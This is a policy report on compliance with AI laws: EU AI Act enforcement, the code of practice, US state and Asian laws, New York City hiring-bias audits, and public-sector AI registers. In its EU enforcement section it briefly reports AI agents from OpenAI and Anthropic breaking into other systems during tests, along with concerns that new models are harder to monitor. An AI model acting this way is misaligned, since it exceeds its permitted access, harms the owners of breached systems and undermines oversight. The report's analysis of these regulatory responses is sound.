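The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha. No major Chinese developer is on the list. The code started with 26 signatories, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, and the Commission does not explain on its page why the list is now shorter.

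xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that the code's other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright terms an overreach, as quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta signed none of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The second complaint has merit because, if officials treat such a code as the normal way to comply, its extra demands can become law in practice without a vote in any parliament.

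The companies that signed had mostly commercial reasons. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet European rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president welcomed direct contact with the AI Office. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google signed but warned that the Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral also signed, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act.

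Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that stay out should expect more requests for information. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that companies could still decline, despite the disadvantages of staying out.

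### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Its staff discussed risk management with developers in "technical compliance dialogues". It still prefers to start with these talks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Access to models depended on companies' goodwill during that year. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A Commission spokesperson said that after August the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos if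 needed.

The new powers began on 2 August 2026 and, according to Christoph, escalate in stages. The AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. A regulation on how to run evaluations and fining proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

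The Commission can also make a company's own promise binding. If a developer under scrutiny offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can accept the offer, give it legal force and close the matter. A promise to hire outside testers, for example, could become an enforceable duty for that one company.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

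The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office had a small staff for this work. In July it employed 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

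Most of these requests seem to have concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a separate set sent to selected developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked them how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and whether they acted on the evaluators' advice, a step the 2023 White House pledges had left out.

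The requests also showed what the AI Office expected companies to have done already. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that supervision was very cooperative until August. According to Mätzler, the office now assumes that a provider has checked which rules apply to it, drafted its documents, and either signed the code or found another way to do what the code's three chapters require.

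By mid-October, attention had turned to the summer's breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A regulator without legal powers would have had to accept the documents the companies volunteered.

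The questions became more specific in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

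An investigation might fail because the Act exempts research and both sets of breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but several lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. If the lawyers are right, the EU can fine a developer over a released model but not over one that breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. The White House accord, by contrast, covers models in training.

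Politics could also slow enforcement, because most of the developers that the AI Office would want to investigate are American. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

The breaches also make the benefit of signing less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code but have faced the most public questioning, and it is unclear whether Meta, which refused to sign, has received more requests than the signatories. Other companies won't know how much signing helps until the Commission visibly treats a company that refused to sign worse than those that signed.

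### What European companies and regulators can show so far

The best early evidence of compliance concerns training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, looked for the public summaries of training data that the Act requires (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, so about two thirds of the expected summaries existed.

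AIAL noticed many new summaries as the enforcement date arrived, although publishing them had been mandatory for a year. The threat of fines is the obvious explanation. Some of the increase could also have come from new models, since AIAL did not track the same set of models throughout the year.

The summaries were poor. AIAL mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Under the official template, companies are supposed to list the websites they collected text from, but none had. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister model Sol. These judgments rest on AIAL's reading of the law, and a company might argue that one summary can cover closely related models. Still, the pattern resembles the weaker European impact assessments of the early 2000s.

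Companies' conduct on safety is harder to judge. At the end of July, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that the law influenced what OpenAI disclosed, but the explanation does not show that OpenAI changed any of its practices. Uuk describes an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them. The AI Office has the power to check them but has not announced any evaluation of a model.

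### California and New York

California and New York instead made the safety framework itself a legal duty. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the company's risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

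The law's most important requirement is that a company comply with its own framework. Companies could previously ignore a promise to run a test before release, or quietly drop it. In California, breaking that promise can now cost up to $1 million per violation, and a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The duty to explain addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues had found.

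However, companies still write their own commitments. A developer that commits to pausing at a certain threshold can break the law by continuing, so a cautious lawyer would recommend saying only that it "may consider" a pause, which would let it continue legally. The law also requires companies to say how they use outside evaluators, but not to use them.

The reporting rules have a gap as well. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone or if another part of the definition applies, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the incident might not have to be reported.

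Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out the ban.

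| Law | Main rules in force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
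| Japan's AI Promotion Act | September 2025 | None |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $5 million, and a developer with $10 billion in revenue has a 10% chance of being caught if it skips them. Its expected fine in California is at most $100,000 for one violation, so skipping the tests would save money. Under the European maximum, the expected fine is about $30 million, so testing would be much cheaper. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, and a company also risks its reputation and private lawsuits, but the difference between the two laws is large enough to matter.

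Anthropic's compliance framework and the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 suggest that laws like California's changed what companies write. There is much less evidence on whether these laws changed testing or release decisions.

Under the law, critics can also accuse a company of acting illegally when it does not follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cyberattacks, without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The accusation does not establish a violation, but two years earlier a dispute over the wording of a voluntary framework would have had no legal consequences.

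### Washington's attempts to override state law

Federal action could remove these state duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state law, and has opposed every federal attempt to do so since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

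Congress could override state AI laws, and some members have offered national rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. California's law does not require audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

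Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. In the meantime, large developers have to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the New York law.

### South Korea and Japan

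South Korea and Japan led international efforts on voluntary AI safety and then passed different kinds of law. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit and passed its AI Basic Act that December. Japan started the Hiroshima process in 2023 and passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025.

The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Those that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, need a risk management plan and human oversight. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies without a Korean office have to appoint a representative there.

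The law is less strict about impact assessments. Suppliers of high-impact AI need only make an effort to assess how it could affect people's basic rights. But Korean government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to the state have a commercial reason to do an assessment.

So far the law has mostly led companies to prepare for compliance. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, so there is no record of penalties yet. Preparation also started slowly. Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect, and only about 2% said they had a proper plan for complying. A large company could treat even the maximum fine as a minor expense, so an order to correct a problem may matter more to it, especially if the order is public.

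Japan's law has no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and it lets officials investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. Ministers hoped this approach would encourage investment while existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime dealt with the worst abuses. The government adopted a national AI plan and guidelines for the responsible use of AI in December 2025.

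An early case concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had prompted to produce sexualised images of real people. In January 2026 the Japanese government asked the social network X, which hosts Grok, to fix the problem, and X restricted the feature that month. This is weak evidence for the Japanese approach, because X was also under pressure over the same images from regulators in Britain, the EU and elsewhere, some with the power to impose heavy fines.

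Japanese companies do volunteer information more readily than South Korean ones, and have filed many more Hiroshima reports. But this may be due more to their loyalty to a process their own government started than to the law. Korean companies were also busy with domestic obligations. Neither country has published evidence that its law made companies test their models more thoroughly, though it is too early to expect much.

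### How laws borrow voluntary standards

Legislators often point to an existing standard instead of writing technical rules themselves. They most often cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework advises organisations on how to find, measure and manage risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, similar in structure to ISO 14001, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it.

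A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company avoid liability for a violation it found through its own internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, named both standards as a benchmark for a reasonable risk management programme. California's SB 53 is less specific and requires developers to explain how their frameworks draw on national and international standards.

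Government purchasing can have a similar effect. In 2023 California's governor ordered state agencies to draw on the NIST framework in their guidelines for buying generative AI. Suppliers can still ignore the framework, but they may then have more to explain when they bid for contracts.

The standard remains voluntary in all these cases, but the law changes what a company gains by following it. A company that might have to defend itself in a Texas court has a reason to keep records of its tests that a NIST recommendation alone would not give it. However, a certificate could become a substitute for good results. Like ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for management rather than results, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model. The EU has not accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

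### Whether voluntary practice leads to law or delays it

Supporters of voluntary practice say that it makes later laws easier to pass, and California offers the best evidence. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and made developers able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a much less strict bill that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that many of them already had.

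The sequence suggests that voluntary practice affected the content of the law more than its timing. California's legislators were ready to regulate before most companies had published a framework, but the provisions that became law were those that companies had already accepted. New York's bill similarly lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and kept its disclosure duties. Voluntary practice may therefore make a law easier to pass while limiting how far it goes.

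In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act came before the voluntary code. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the White House pledges. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to comply with the Act's main duties early (European Commission's *AI Act*). Both the code and the Pact prepared companies for an existing law.

Critics say that companies use voluntary promises to delay law, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, in place of binding duties in the Act. A month later negotiators kept the duties and gave codes of practice a supporting role. The 2026 White House accord may also have eased pressure for a federal law, but Congress had already failed to pass a general AI law before the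 accord existed, so the accord can't be the main reason for that failure.

Neither side usually mentions that standards have delayed regulation. The EU was due to apply its rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. It postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Christoph explains that the proposed delay depended on whether technical standards were ready. A law that relies on standards bodies for its details may be delayed until those bodies finish their work.

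None of these cases shows what would have happened without the voluntary practice. Comparing South Korea and Japan is a useful check, because both governments had sponsored voluntary commitments but only South Korea went on to pass a law with fines. Sponsoring a pledge evidently does not commit a government to passing such a law or to avoiding one.

### Whether European rules apply outside Europe

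The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to leave and running two systems costs too much. The cost of running two systems varies a lot between the duties in the AI Act.

A European duty to test models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and protect their weights should also benefit people outside Europe. If a developer tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the result applies in every country. If it then trains the model to refuse such requests, it would gain little by removing the safeguard for Americans. Protecting model weights also helps people elsewhere, since a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere. However, American companies had begun most of this work before the Act, and it is difficult to say how much the Act added.

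Companies can easily confine the effects of other duties to Europe, for example by showing a warning only to European users or leaving a feature out of the European product. X did something similar with Grok in January 2026, when it blocked some images of real people only in places where they were illegal. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld from the EU its Llama models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. There, European rules changed what Europeans could use but had no visible effect on the product elsewhere.

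Disclosure falls between the two. Anyone can read a training summary once it is online, but AIAL found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from the model's main documentation. OpenAI seems to have treated the summary as European paperwork. Among Chinese developers, AIAL found only one summary, from MiniMax, although several others had recently released capable models. Market access has not yet led most of them to comply even formally. They may expect little enforcement, since anyone in Europe can download an open model from another country and a regulator would struggle to recall it.

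The AI Office's power to withdraw a model also applies only within the EU. A developer could release a model in the United States, finish the European documents a month later and then launch it in Europe. The developer would comply with the AI Act, but the model could already be causing harm elsewhere.

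## Hiring-bias audits and government AI registers: how far legal duties were followed

The European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, so its law has a short record. Some narrower duties are older. New York City has required employers to check automated hiring tools for bias since July 2023, and Canada and Britain require their government departments to publish information about automated systems. Researchers and state auditors have studied how far employers and officials complied with these rules.

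### What New York requires

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, sometimes before anyone has read their applications. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to private employers, employment agencies and city agencies that use such tools for hiring or promotion in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The notice must explain how to request another form of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

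A bias audit compares a hiring tool's results for people of different sexes and races. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

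American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no such limit, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it after publishing the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Missing data can make the ratio almost useless. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 30 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.5. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that 83% of published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For audits that disclosed how many were missing, they calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios in the same way. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios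 would be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law would apply to an employer that gives the software's score half the weight and splits the rest between the interview and the CV, but not to one that gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Job seekers cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

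For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer. The searches and follow-up emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

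Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses. The researchers had also added employers already known to have published audits to the pool they sampled from, so the rate among otherwise similar employers could be lower than the 5% they found.

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it does not use such a tool, or because it gives the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. It may have emailed its notice to applicants, as the law allows, and the students would not have seen it because they sent no applications. Other employers may be in breach because they have never heard of the law, are using the tool while they look for an auditor, or are keeping an audit private.

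Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that complied but can't calculate the compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law, so the law changed its hiring without producing an audit.

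### Reasons to keep an audit private

An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold audits with low ratios. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

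Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the previous result, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one of them is low. It also shows that some employers did publish unflattering figures.

Even published audits were not always meaningful tests. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and some ran their calculations on randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the company that had posted the audit.

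### The state's audit of the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

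Neither review covered the employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

For everyone else, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of those calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about.

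Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for breaches on its own initiative but rarely did. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the department also made little use of the experts in the city's technology office, although it admitted that it lacked technical skills. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would probably not have seen any, because it had mostly checked companies that were already publishing audits.

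New York's law had a penalty, but whether it covered an employer depended on facts that only employers knew, and the department seldom inspected anyone. Later state laws have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audit. Illinois has gone further in regulating results, and since January 2026 it has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions.

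### Canada's impact assessments

Governments have similar trouble tracking their own software. Another state audit, in August 2026, criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its March list was its longest yet.

Canada has had a stricter rule for longer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using an automated decision system. Officials fill in an online questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sorts the resulting score into one of four levels, from little or no impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (above 75%). The level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

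By April 2024, the public list contained 18 assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had found 303 automated tools by then, 95% of them in federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The government replied that most of these tools did not need an assessment because the directive covers only uses that directly affect people or businesses.

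That reply is at least partly right. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the duty to systems that help make administrative decisions and that departments developed or bought after April 2020. Redden's list also included software for tracking invasive plants and abandoned projects, so 18 out of 303 is not a compliance rate.

The government could not have calculated the real rate either. In September 2025 a Treasury Board official said there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI uses, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* (2025). The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department. That department may make more automated decisions than others, or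 the others may have neglected their duty.

Officials reviewing the rules internally also warned that their scope was too narrow and risked "damaging public trust", according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks.

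Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. The register includes early experiments but leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use.

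The register is much better than having no list, but it cannot show how many impact assessments are missing. Many of the listed systems make no decisions about the public, and the register has no field for risks. The entries also give little information about how much judgement staff use, how they are trained, or how uncertain a system's output is. Someone refused a visa might learn from the register that software had sorted the applications, but not how much the officer relied on the software.

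### Britain's transparency records

Britain is the best place to compare a voluntary practice with a mandate, because it used the same form for both. In November 2021 the government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that public bodies could choose to fill in to explain how and why they used an algorithmic tool. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

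There were 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). So only about six had appeared in the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

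The mandate probably explains most of this growth, but not all of it. The government published 36 records over a few months before May 2025, and ten of them came from local councils and devolved administrations, which the central mandate did not cover.

The announcement was not enough by itself either. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not make teams submit their records straight away. Her team planned to work with departments in stages. Each department had to list its algorithmic tools, identify those that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions affecting the public, and then publish a record for each of those.

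The government also met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. But a department could still have met the target if it had overlooked a tool or wrongly decided that the rules did not cover it. The target also excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

The Treasury's control of money backed Britain's forecasting rule. The Government Digital Service's account of the transparency mandate describes phases and guidance but no inspector or penalty. An official evaluation in March 2026, listed in the Service's *Working in the open*, examined whether the records improved public understanding and trust. It analysed published records, so it was not designed to find missing ones.

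### Public registers in other countries

An OECD survey found that 35 of 36 national governments used AI, but only three required agencies to list their uses, while ten had lists that agencies could choose to contribute to. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites these figures and compares 8,368 records from national and international sources covering 72 countries.

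The American inventory had 3,611 entries, the Dutch register 1,507 and the British one 133. These totals poorly measure how much AI each government uses, because almost 45% of the American systems were still in development and Britain's rules cover only tools that affect or interact with the public.

Das and Guha sorted the registers' questions into 23 types. The American inventory covered 21 of them, but on average only 55% of its entries had an answer. Argentina's register covered only five types but had answers for all of them. Only the American and Dutch registers had questions about risks, and only the American one had a place to explain how someone could appeal, so in most of these countries people can't learn from the register what could go wrong with a system or how to object to it.

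The lists also differed in which systems they included. Public Sector Tech Watch, a multi-country database, had 135 British records, but Das and Guha could match only six of them to the 133 in Britain's own list. They may have missed some matches because of differences in names or definitions, but neither list is likely to be close to complete.

Das and Guha also tested whether registers launched around the same time were similar, as they might be if governments were copying one another. For each pair, they divided the number of question types found in both registers by the number found in at least one. Two registers with ten types each, eight of them in common, would score 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and other pairs 0.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no clear regional pattern.

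Das and Guha warn that even a strong resemblance would not have proved copying, because any government listing its software would probably ask for each system's name, purpose and responsible agency. Governments can also borrow the idea of a register and write their own questions, so a weak resemblance does not show that they ignored one another. The test covered only 16 sources, too few to detect a small effect. Records of contact between governments are better evidence. Estonia, for example, translated the British standard and tried it out under a partnership with Britain.

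### Whether compliance rises with time

Low early numbers may only mean that the people responsible are still learning what to do. When Britain published its detailed rules, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, expected more records to follow but thought it too early to judge the mandate, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*. The number of records has since risen sharply. The World Privacy Forum reported that Canada's assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined the computing staff who had often written the early ones.

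| Duty | Early count | Later count | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | 25 reports for 2023 | 19 more by early November 2024 | A scope outsiders can check, a list of covered employers, regular inspection |
| Canadian impact assessments | None before the 2019 directive | 18 by April 2024 | A broad enough scope, a complete list of systems |
| British transparency records | About 6 by May 2024 | 125 by April 2026 | An outside check of departments' lists, a penalty |

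New York's figures do not show the same growth. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and others still had a few weeks left to publish. But more than a year after the law took effect, there was no sign that audits were becoming routine. Nobody had contacted most New York employers, whereas British departments had a deadline and help from a central team.

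That could change, because the city's department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It promised to train its staff, send complaints to the right place, check that audits are renewed each year and consult the technology office. It refused to develop ways to find possible breaches without a complaint, or to research why so few people complain, so an employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing is still unlikely to be caught.
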